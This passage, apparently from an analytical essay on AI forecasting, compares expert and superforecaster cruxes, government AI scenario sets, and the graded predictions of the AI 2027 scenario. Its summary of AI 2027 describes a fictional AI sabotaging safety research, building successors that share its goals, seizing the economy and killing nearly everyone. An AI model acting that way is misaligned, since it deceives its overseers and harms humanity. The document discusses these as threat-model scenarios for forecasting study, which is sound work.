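| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between them, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, while a no would narrow it. A kind of average of their two forecasts puts the chance of a yes at 22 percent, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, apparently because they measured the reduction on a logarithmic scale, where it comes to 5.35 percent.

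That one point comes entirely from Yael and Blake giving different probabilities of a yes. With Yael's 31.5 percent, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today, because nobody can consistently expect evidence to move their own forecast in a particular direction. With Blake's 15 percent, it is 20.9 points. So they can expect the question to bring their forecasts closer only because one of them must be misjudging the chance of a yes.

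The same rule limits how much the skeptics could say they would move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can give at most a 10 percent chance to evidence that would raise it to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is 0.1 percent. The median skeptic would raise their estimate tenfold if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but gave that only a 1 percent chance.

### Questions that have since resolved

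Most of the collaboration's questions run until 2030, but some from the 2022 tournament have already resolved, and the superforecasters did poorly on the ones about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the scores language models reached on three tests.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
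|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

The ratios multiply to about 17, or four bits of evidence in favor of the experts. But the tests were not independent, since one mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve could explain all three results. Both groups also expected the Olympiad gold too late, with the experts predicting 2030 and the superforecasters 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, including those on climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

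*Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025 to track whether people change their minds about AI as evidence comes in. The institute later corrected its account of one question, in which panelists were predicting other people's answers. The fourth survey, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asked whether AI will speed up AI research. In June 2026 the panel returned to an earlier question for the first time, on AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The next survey, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The panel can track opinion from now on, but it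 was not designed to find out whether Blake or Yael has changed position since 2023.

### Distant disagreement or weak questions

The cruxes may have been poor because the two sides disagree mainly about the distant future. Both groups in the collaboration thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically important cognitive work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, at 40 percent, and the skeptics put it at 30 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. If that is the real difference, no event before 2030 could settle much of it.

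They also disagreed about what events would mean. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, the skeptics gave 2 percent, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. Yet ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some would see it as evidence that people could control powerful AI, while others would see it as evidence that dangerous AI was coming.

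The other explanation is that the search was too weak. Ten minutes is not long to work out what an event would imply for the year 2100. When participants spent an hour considering what it would mean if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk in that case fell from 37 to 17 percent. Nobody gave forecasts for several surprising events happening together. People may well also change their minds more than they predict. Concerned participants said new AI policies would not move them much, yet some lowered their forecasts within weeks because governments had started paying attention.

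A better search does seem to help. In its conditional trees project, the institute interviewed AI experts to build branching sets of questions, in which each forecast depends on the answers to earlier ones. It reported in 2024 that eight superforecasters judged the resulting questions to be, on average, nine times as informative about AI risk as popular questions from forecasting sites. Such questions can still be only slightly informative if the popular ones carry very little information. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* make opposed forecasts, and their writers also failed to find a good question for separating the two in 2025.

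Both explanations are probably partly true, but the institute's scores also understate how much an outsider could learn from the questions. The scores measure how much participants expect to change their estimates while keeping their own views of how the world works. Someone who has not taken a side can use the likelihood ratio instead. The concerned group gave the ARC Evals question 25 percent and the skeptics gave it 1 percent, so a yes would favor the concerned group by 25 to 1, or 4.6 bits, and a no would favor the skeptics by 99 to 75, or 0.4 bits. An outsider who trusted both groups equally and averaged their final estimates would start with a risk estimate of about 10 percent. A yes would raise it to about 19 percent and a no would lower it to just under 9 percent, even if neither group changed its own estimate.

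This calculation depends on the auxiliary assumption that whoever is right about AI in 2030 is also more likely to be right about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues leave that open. The assumption would be safer if each group had derived its forecast for 2030 from the same beliefs that led to its forecast for 2100. Christiano said he had not derived his 8 percent forecast for a gold medal that way.

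## Government and institute scenario sets for AI

Governments usually prepare for an uncertain future by having analysts write several scenarios. The analysts treat each scenario as possible, without assigning probabilities or trying to settle which is right. The UK government, the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries) and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, have published such scenario sets for AI.

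### Scenario planning since Shell

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in the early 1970s. Its planners, led by Pierre Wack, described a future in which oil-producing countries sharply raised oil prices, and asked managers what they would do. The price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. Shell still publishes scenarios, and the Centre for Future Generations names Shell's 2025 energy scenarios as one of its models.

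Planners list the drivers of change that are both important and uncertain, choose a few, and give each two or more possible values. In a common version, described by the research group Convergence Analysis, two drivers with two extremes each make a grid of four scenarios. Planners then write a story for each scenario and test a proposed policy against all of them. A policy that works in every scenario is fairly safe to adopt without knowing which one will come true.

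The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of drivers. Five yes-or-no drivers allow 32 and nine allow 512. One AI study that Convergence Analysis reviews had 14 drivers with several values each, which allow more than 15 million. Planners therefore have to discard nearly all of the combinations, mostly by judgment.

### Refusing to give probabilities

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) gives the most general reason for leaving out probabilities. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and holds that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) reports that the experts consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict AI progress. The Centre for Future Generations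 considered assigning likelihoods but left them out because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it. Convergence Analysis adds that AI forecasters often have no similar past cases from which to take a base rate, and that forecasters in a 2019 AI tournament barely beat chance.

These are good reasons to keep probabilities modest, but not to leave them out. A planner who knows nothing that favors any of five mutually exclusive scenarios can give each 20 percent, or somewhat less to leave room for a catch-all. Tetlock's finding that detailed stories inflate probability estimates is a better argument for leaving them out, but planners can avoid this by estimating the probabilities before they write the stories.

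Forecasters object that a scenario set without probabilities cannot be wrong. GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of all its scenarios, so almost any event will match one of them. Planners would reply that they are not making predictions and that a scenario can be useful even if it never happens. The second claim is true when one policy suits every scenario. GO-Science's earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), identifies a few such policies, including training people to use AI safely.

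Most policies help in only some scenarios. Suppose a government can spend £1 billion on a precaution that would save £20 billion in one scenario and nothing in the others. The precaution is worth buying if that scenario has more than a 5 percent chance, so a minister who decides either way has in effect judged whether the probability is above that level. Convergence Analysis, which recommends scenario planning, concedes that most strategies will work only in some scenarios, and that planners then have to decide which ones are more likely.

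Governments and institutes may judge some scenarios more likely than others without writing it down. GO-Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its 2026 report, yet it states in its key findings that a few companies are expected to keep dominating the most advanced AI. In one of its five scenarios, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, so GO-Science apparently thinks that scenario is less likely. When the UK health department adapted the set, it treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption and used only the three scenarios that include it. That assumption may be right, but the department gave the two slower scenarios no weight in its planning, and nobody can later score that choice as a forecast.

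### The UK scenarios of 2023

GO-Science wrote its first set of scenarios quickly, for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and published it in April 2025. It consulted more than 70 experts and grouped 27 uncertainties into five drivers. It cut the 32 combinations to 13 by removing the least coherent, and the experts voted for the final five. GO-Science scored each from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

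| Driver in 2030 | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Open access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the first scenario, open-source developers release powerful agents that anyone can misuse. In the second, companies automate jobs with specialized systems, and the public turns against them. In the third, criminals and authoritarian states exploit a crowded market of middling systems. In the fourth, a large company launches a system close to human-level general AI that nobody can fully test. In the fifth, progress is slow and investors leave.

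GO-Science says that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive. Most of their content is compatible, since criminals could misuse AI while companies used it to replace workers. But AI Disappoints and Knife's Edge are rivals on capability, because the most capable systems of 2030 cannot score both 1 and 5.

The set also leaves out futures that GO-Science considers plausible. GO-Science wanted to test new policies against the scenarios, so it included no new action by the UK government and no mostly favorable future. But it also called government inaction before 2030 implausible. Probabilities for the five scenarios could therefore add up to well under 100 percent, and the set has no catch-all scenario for the rest.

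### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD's scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI capabilities improve. Hobbs and colleagues call them Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The pace depends on uncertainties such as whether larger models keep getting better, whether training in step-by-step reasoning carries over from mathematics to messier problems, whether the supply of computing power keeps growing, and how much AI speeds up its own development. For each scenario they examine in detail, Hobbs and colleagues give reasons for and against it and sometimes a historical parallel. One such parallel is that passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, near the speed of sound.

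Only one of the four speeds can be right about overall progress to 2030, which makes this the closest of the three sets to a list of rival hypotheses. The scenarios also include numbers, such as the length of software task, in human expert time, that AI can finish at least half the time. Hobbs and colleagues put it at four hours in mid-2030 if progress stalls and two days if it slows. If progress continues, AI can do many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month.

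These figures are for 2030, but the lower ones can be proved wrong sooner. For Progress Stalls, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the task length would double once from its 2025 level and then stay there. They used evidence up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. That same month, according to GO-Science, the best models reached about 12 hours on the measure kept by the testing organization METR, three times the level assumed for the stall. In November 2026, METR reported up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The two days for Progress Slows seem to mean 48 hours, because the same list gives a driving time as ten hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would pass 48 hours in early 2027 instead of mid-2030.

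This is strong evidence against Progress Stalls as a description of software engineering. It is weaker evidence about AI as a whole, because the scenario also covers skills such as controlling robots. Hobbs and colleagues also wrote two variants of each scenario. In one, Simple AI Agents, progress largely stalls but AI still handles complex work in fields with plenty of training data, such as software. A defender of Progress Stalls could legitimately turn to that variant, since it was published before most of these results. However, the eight variants increase the number of ways the scenarios could be right from four to twelve.

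### The Centre for Future Generations' branching futures

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre's five scenarios: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Most split near the end. The Plateau, for instance, leads either to "A Bright Winter", in which developers stop training larger models, or to "Decentralised Mayhem", in which cyberattacks multiply.

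The Centre started with 25 drivers and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer:

- AI agents can reliably do common office tasks
- AI can make AI research at least three times as fast
- safeguards prevent large-scale misuse
- a method is known for making very capable AI share its developer's goals
- the leading US developer is less than a year ahead of China's
- one developer is at least a year ahead of all others
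- anyone can download a very large model
- the US and China are racing for a decisive advantage
- at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, China and the EU, agree to restrict dangerous AI

Several of the nine questions are precise enough to bet on. For example, the Centre counts a downloadable model as very large if training it took more than 10²⁷ calculations. Two scenarios that answer any of the questions differently cannot both be true, at least by the end date.

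But the Centre for Future Generations also discarded combinations because they were less useful to policymakers. It left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, though it said it did not consider these unlikely. As with the UK set, a reader can't assume that one of the five will come true.

The Centre drafted the stories year by year and added two numerical measures. One is the amount of computing used in the largest training run, starting from about 4.6 × 10²⁶ calculations in 2024. In Take-off this grows 3.5-fold in the first year, and each later year's growth factor is 0.9 times the last. In The Plateau the figures are 2.5 and 0.7. The largest run in Take-off would therefore be 1.4 times as large as in The Plateau at the end of 2025, 2.5 times at the end of 2026 and almost six times at the end of 2027. Companies rarely disclose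 these amounts, so outsiders could hardly have detected the 2025 gap but would find the 2027 gap difficult to miss.

The other measure is the score on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research tasks where a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The Centre expected 1.21 by the end of 2025 in Take-off, but gains of only 0.05 to 0.1 a year if progress was gradual. A score near 1.2 or near 0.8 would therefore have distinguished Take-off from gradual progress within months of publication. But the Centre calls the figures illustrations and doesn't specify how far a score could differ from them before it counted as evidence against a scenario.

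| Question | UK, 2023 | OECD, 2026 | Centre for Future Generations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the scenarios exclude one another? | Mostly not | Yes, on overall speed | Yes, where the nine answers differ |
| Are there dated signposts? | 15 turning points for 2025, mostly vague | Task lengths for mid-2030 | Yearly events and two numerical measures |
| Do the scenarios give them different probabilities? | No | No, but different values | No, but different values |
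| Has the publisher checked them? | It revised the set in 2026 without scoring the turning points | No check known | It updated drafts for new events, but no later check is known |

### The 2023 scenarios in late 2026

The UK set is old enough to check, because for each scenario GO-Science listed "key turning points in 2025" that would have led to it. The table compares seven of the 15 turning points with what happened, relying largely on the evidence in GO-Science's own update.

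| Scenario | Turning point for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips | No such disruption |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centers pushes developers toward specialized AI | Developers concentrated on general-purpose agents |
| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states' AI products sell abroad at low prices | Cheap Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, spread worldwide |
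| Knife's Edge | A new architecture ends fears that scaling has reached its limit | Progress stayed rapid, but mainly because of new training methods |
| Knife's Edge | An AI-driven medical breakthrough wins over the public | Public opinion remained mixed |
| AI Disappoints | Investors flee and cause a brief financial crisis | Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled |
| AI Disappoints | Ridicule in the media keeps use low | ChatGPT reached about 800 million weekly users |

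AI Disappoints did worst. Both of its turning points failed, and models have already surpassed its description of 2030, in which AI still struggles with complex reasoning. Results for the other scenarios are mixed. DeepSeek's success fits Wild West, but it also fits Unpredictable Advanced AI, where open-source researchers learn to get by with less computing power, so it does little to distinguish between the two. Another sign of Wild West was the sale of criminal chatbots for phishing. Criminals were already selling one, WormGPT, in the summer of 2023, so seeing this sign in 2025 provided little new evidence.

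Without probabilities, it is hard to say how much even the clear failures should count, and anyone can pick whichever figure suits their argument. Suppose GO-Science had given an investment bust in 2025 a 50 percent chance under AI Disappoints and 5 percent under the other scenarios. The absence of a bust would then favor the others by 95 to 50, or about 0.9 bits. If it had given the bust only 10 percent under AI Disappoints, the absence would favor the others by less than 0.1 bits.

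GO-Science replaced the set in June 2026. The new scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability by 2030. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, it matches most people at most mental tasks, and in Take-Off it surpasses experts at virtually all of them. GO-Science again says the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, although the three trajectories nearly are.

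An annex matches each new scenario to an old one and explains the changes. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn because AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". This revision is sensible and amounts to admitting that the old scenario had failed. But GO-Science did not report which turning points had occurred, and it also changed the capability scale. A score of 1 now stands for systems substantially better than those of 2026, so in Slow Burn AI writes nearly all code by 2030. Readers who compare only the scores will miss how much more capable AI is in the new lowest scenario than in the old one.

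The new set is also harder to check early. It has no list of turning points. The first dated events that distinguish the scenarios are a market correction in 2028, which happens in both slow scenarios, and the arrival in 2029 of AI that can do most remote jobs. GO-Science advises users to ask what they would need to measure to know which future they were moving toward, but doesn't suggest any measures.

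### From scenarios to forecasting questions

Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND, an American research institute, and Molly Hickman of Metaculus have proposed a way to find that answer. They call it integrated strategic forecasting, and it combines scenario planning with forecasts from a crowd. The work proceeds as follows:

1. Agree on the topic, the time span, the purpose and the people who will use the results.
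2. Write scenarios in the usual way.
3. Break each scenario down into drivers, smaller drivers, and signals that would show a driver at work.
4. Turn the signals into questions with clear answers, and keep those with the highest value of information.
5. Arrange the questions on a map that links each one to its signal and driver.
6. Collect forecasts, feed the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios, and reconsider the scenarios when an answer is surprising.
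7. Brief policymakers in time for their planning decisions, then repeat.

Both slow scenarios in the UK's 2026 set, for example, include a market correction in 2028. A usable forecasting question would be whether the combined value of five named AI companies will fall by 40 percent within any one-year period before the end of 2028. Suppose a crowd of forecasters puts the probability at 34 percent.

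A minister cannot tell from that number alone how likely slow progress is. Someone also has to estimate how likely a crash is if one of the slow scenarios is unfolding, and how likely it is otherwise. Suppose these chances are 90 percent and 20 percent. If *p* is the probability of a slow scenario, then 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.34, which gives *p* = 20 percent. A crash would raise this to 53 percent, and no crash would lower it to 3 percent. The 90 percent is probably too high, though, because progress could slow without a crash. The crash would then be only a detail of the slow scenarios, and its absence would be much weaker evidence against slow progress.

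The main gain for scenario planners is that events can count against a scenario before 2030. Planners also get a warning early enough to change a policy. They lose some protection against unlikely futures, because a minister who sees 3 percent next to a scenario may stop preparing for it, however bad it would be. They may also neglect drivers that are hard to turn into a question, such as public trust.

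Forecasters can choose questions with a purpose, because each one is tied to a decision somebody has to make. But they also inherit the planners' list of drivers, including its gaps. Crowd forecasts can also be wrong, as the superforecasters' were about AI's progress in mathematics.

Agachi and colleagues describe the approach as exploratory. A fair trial would give some planners the combined method and others only the scenarios or only the forecasts, and compare their decisions once the forecasting questions had resolved. Heuer's matrix also seemed sensible, and analysts used it for years before anyone ran a trial of that kind.

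## AI 2027: one detailed scenario checked against events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a single detailed scenario for the next few years of AI. The UK and OECD planners had declined to say which of their scenarios they expected, but *AI 2027* was presented as a best guess, with dates and figures that anyone could check later. The project has since graded the scenario several times. The grades measure how fast events have moved along the predicted path, but not whether a rival scenario would have predicted them better.

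### Writing the story

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project. The forecaster Eli Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises that simulated the development of advanced AI, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

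In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that details give people something definite to disagree with but make a scenario less likely to come true. For example, the team gave the specific set of goals that the AI has in the scenario a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves out too many unlikely events. A shock with a 3 percent chance each month would never be included, even though it has a 67 percent chance of happening at least once in three years. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more surprises.

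The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads its competitors by three to nine months. In mid-2025, AI assistants are impressive but unreliable, while coding agents begin to change programmers' work. By early 2026, AI software improves 1.5 times as fast with AI's help as it would with people working alone. In early 2027, AI can do nearly all of the coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. Automating AI research then lets the company go in about a year from automated coding to superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Researchers find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and someone who has quit leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. With China only a few months behind, a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down.

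### Two endings from one set of premises

If the committee votes to keep racing, the AI builds successors that share its goals, gains control of the economy, and kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design and gets an AI that does what its developers intended.

The two endings of AI 2027 are not rival scenarios. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the second to show a more hopeful outcome "starting from roughly the same premises". Everything before the vote is equally probable under both endings, so those events have a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot serve as signposts. The vote itself would not show which view of AI was correct, because it would reveal only what a committee decided.

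The slowdown ending assumes that a few months are enough to make such an AI safe, which is disputed. Lifland said the team tried to write a good ending in which the safety work took longer, but couldn't find politics that seemed realistic. Two scenarios that differed on how long this work takes would be real rivals. The race ending is not such a rival, because it would be equally possible whether the work took three months or ten years.

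AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), is "a recommendation, not a prediction", so it isn't a rival either. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 until 2040. Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Slow progress over the next few years would therefore not be evidence for *AI 2040* over *AI 2027*.

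### The 2021 forerunner

Kokotajlo had written a scenario like this before, in an August 2021 blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like* that described the years up to 2026. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted that language models would reason step by step and use more computing power while answering, that the US would restrict exports of AI chips, and that companies would spend $100 million on training one model.

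Kokotajlo's 2021 post was less accurate about society. He had remarked that AI propaganda was less effective than feared, and he confirmed in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that he was referring to the post. He and his colleagues concede that the post got many things wrong but call it surprisingly successful overall. The successes they list are impressive, but the list doesn't measure how accurate the post was as a whole.

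The AI Futures Project's follow-up post, also titled *AI 2027*, reports a bet on how the two scenarios compare. The researcher Jan Kulveit will pay $800 if the new scenario proves as accurate as the old one by April 2028, and will receive $100 if it doesn't. Kulveit can expect to profit only if the new scenario has at least an 89 percent chance of being less accurate. The post's author, though part of the project, thinks the bet is practically a gift to Kulveit.

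### Prizes for alternatives

According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the project also offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It named three existing scenarios that would have qualified for the $2,500. One was *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, so an entry evidently did not have to take a different view of AI.

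None of the AI Futures Project's blog post titles up to October 2026 announces a winner, and it is unclear whether anyone received the $2,500. The follow-up post discusses one alternative, by someone called Yitzi, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the explosion in AI abilities into the next decade. The project replied that this could happen. If three such shocks are independent and each has a 30 percent chance, there is about a 66 percent chance that at least one will happen, but only a 3 percent chance that all three will.

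Yitzi's shocks are observable, but they are poor signposts. Someone who fully accepts the project's view of AI can also expect a market crash to slow AI development. A crash would therefore show that chance had altered events, without showing that the project was wrong about how AI research works.

A better example of a rival's signpost apparently came from outside the prize offer. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) denied the scenario's claim that by July 2027 AI would make it possible to produce a video game of 2025 quality in one month. This prediction has a date, and people can check it. But in the comments on the LessWrong copy, one of the scenario's writers agreed with most of Lunt's predictions in the median case, and explained that *AI 2027* was roughly an 80th-percentile forecast for speed. A failed prediction in the story would therefore be weak evidence against the writer,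 who had expected it to fail.

The project noticed a related problem with the bets people offered, most of which depended on whether an explosion in AI abilities would happen in 2027 or 2028. It asked for bets on what would happen if one did, but those bets cannot help anyone decide beforehand whether one is coming.

### The pace multiplier

The first grades came out in February 2026 as AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, the project estimated a pace multiplier, which is in effect:

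pace = time the scenario took to reach a value / time reality took to reach it

In the scenario, the leading company's valuation rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October. The same increase took OpenAI about six months, compared with two or three in the scenario, and Lifland later put the actual pace at 44 percent of the scenario's.

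| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October | 44% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Depends on the curve used | | 66% or 104% |
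| AI's effect on the speed of AI software research | | | 17% |

Growth in computing power was mostly on pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing, so the project averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave an overall pace of 58 to 66 percent, or roughly 65. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The project sensibly chose its method because it is more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing than about the amount itself. The choice matters because, if the pace stayed constant, the scenario's date for superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to July 2028 at 84 percent, and to January 2030 at 58 percent.

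There are two figures for task length because the graph that the project originally shared contained an error. The same measurements put reality well behind that graph, at 66 percent of its pace, but slightly ahead of a typical path from the project's model, at 104 percent.

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, objected that the overall figure hides the weakest category, AI's effect on AI research, which he considered the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17 percent came mainly from lowering their estimate of where things stood in April 2025. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the scenario has AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.2 at the start and 1.5 a year later, but the actual factor goes from 1.0 to 1.25. The actual factor ends the year only a sixth of the way from 1.2 to 1.5, so its pace is 17 percent, and at that pace it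 would take six years to reach 1.5. But the factor is growing by 0.25 a year, so it would get there in two.

Their reply is convincing about the rate of progress. It also means they were wrong about the present when they wrote the scenario, a more basic mistake than being wrong about the future. A single number for pace does not separate these two mistakes.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the overall pace in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the measures and the method of averaging, and used 75 percent as a working figure. They had dropped old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from no longer counting a badly wrong prediction. They reported that their largest error was on public concern about AI, as measured by a survey. They also noted that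 China's government, which pulls the country's AI projects together in the scenario's chapter for mid-2026, had apparently not done so.

### What a rival would have predicted

Whether progress at 65 percent of the scenario's pace supports *AI 2027* depends on the rival forecast. Suppose a skeptic had expected 30 percent, and both forecasts have normally distributed errors on a log scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.5. The result then favors *AI 2027* by about 3.5 to 1. If the skeptic had expected 60 percent, the same result would favor the skeptic by about 1.7 to 1. Neither ratio can be calculated from the project's grading, because it doesn't include a rival forecast.

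Data from 2025 did little to show which forecasters had the better timelines. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed a survey in which 421 people had predicted that year's AI progress. Those who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People can expect a later date because they think progress on benchmarks will be slow or because they doubt that benchmarks mean much. Someone who doubts benchmarks could have predicted every score correctly and still think *AI 2027* absurd.

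The project describes its method as writing a detailed path, waiting, checking whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely," and then adjusting the speed. As long as the project judges events to be on track, it treats every shortfall as a delay. The researchers studying sea urchins off Nova Scotia also kept their basic explanation but changed its timetable. The February grading sets no pace below which the path itself would count as wrong.

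Looking for events that resemble the story is even less reliable. FutureSearch had contributed a later date, 2032, to the scenario's research on when AI would outdo the best human programmers. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists parallels between the scenario and real events, including a Pentagon contract for a leading AI company, a model that became good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, and the US government's conflict with Anthropic. But FutureSearch had given government intervention as one reason for expecting a later date, so the conflict fits both forecasts. FutureSearch moved its date by only one year, to 2031.

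Most of the predictions graded so far also come from the part of the scenario that was easier to predict. One reader of Second Thoughts called *AI 2027* "really two stories," an ordinary one up to early 2027 and then an enormous jump, and pointed out that the first doesn't imply the second. The project roughly agrees that the later part is harder to predict, and it starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 because it considers that the last point in the scenario that is anywhere close to a robust prediction.

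### Five months ahead

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on one measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress. Using a new estimate by METR, they calculated that AI had raised the rate of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. This measure is closely related to the category that had scored 17 percent in February.

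This does not mean that everything is five months ahead. In February the project estimated the length of coding task that AI should be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026 if progress kept up with the scenario. Its original model gave about three working weeks and its newer model about a year, some 17 times as long. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, for tasks that models completed only half the time. Those tasks were new and harder, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of a lead.

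The project's forecasters had thought a speed-up this large was unlikely. In August, even their most aggressive model forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave it less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. Whether the result counts against the project's way of thinking depends on the probability a rival model would have given it. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure was 3 percent, and a skeptic who expected AI to be of little use in research would have given 0.1 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 30 to 1 in the project's favor, or about 4.9 bits. If a rival model had given 15 percent, the ratio would be 5 to 1 against the project.

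### Changing dates

The project's forecasters have moved their dates later and then earlier, and news reports often confused what the dates referred to. Three milestones matter here. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

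The table gives each person's median, the date by which they think there is a 50 percent chance of reaching the milestone.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
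| | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November the forecasters also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Earlier changes had been larger. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that in 2018 Kokotajlo's median was about 2070, by late 2020 it was 2030, and two years later it was 2027.

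The year in the scenario's title was never the whole team's median. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication. They kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and "it would be annoying to change". The median can be later than the most likely year if the remaining probability stretches far into the future. The critic Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took the later dates as a retreat. He had a point, since Kokotajlo's median became more than two years later between April 2025 and January 2026, though it then moved earlier again.

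Chamberlin would probably have asked whether this was vacillation, but he worried more about wavering plans than wavering beliefs, and the project's advice has been fairly steady. The team has said throughout that very powerful AI might come soon and that people should prepare, and in November it called for a pause. The team doesn't seem too attached to its theory either, since it revised its probabilities freely, though it was reluctant to redo the story.

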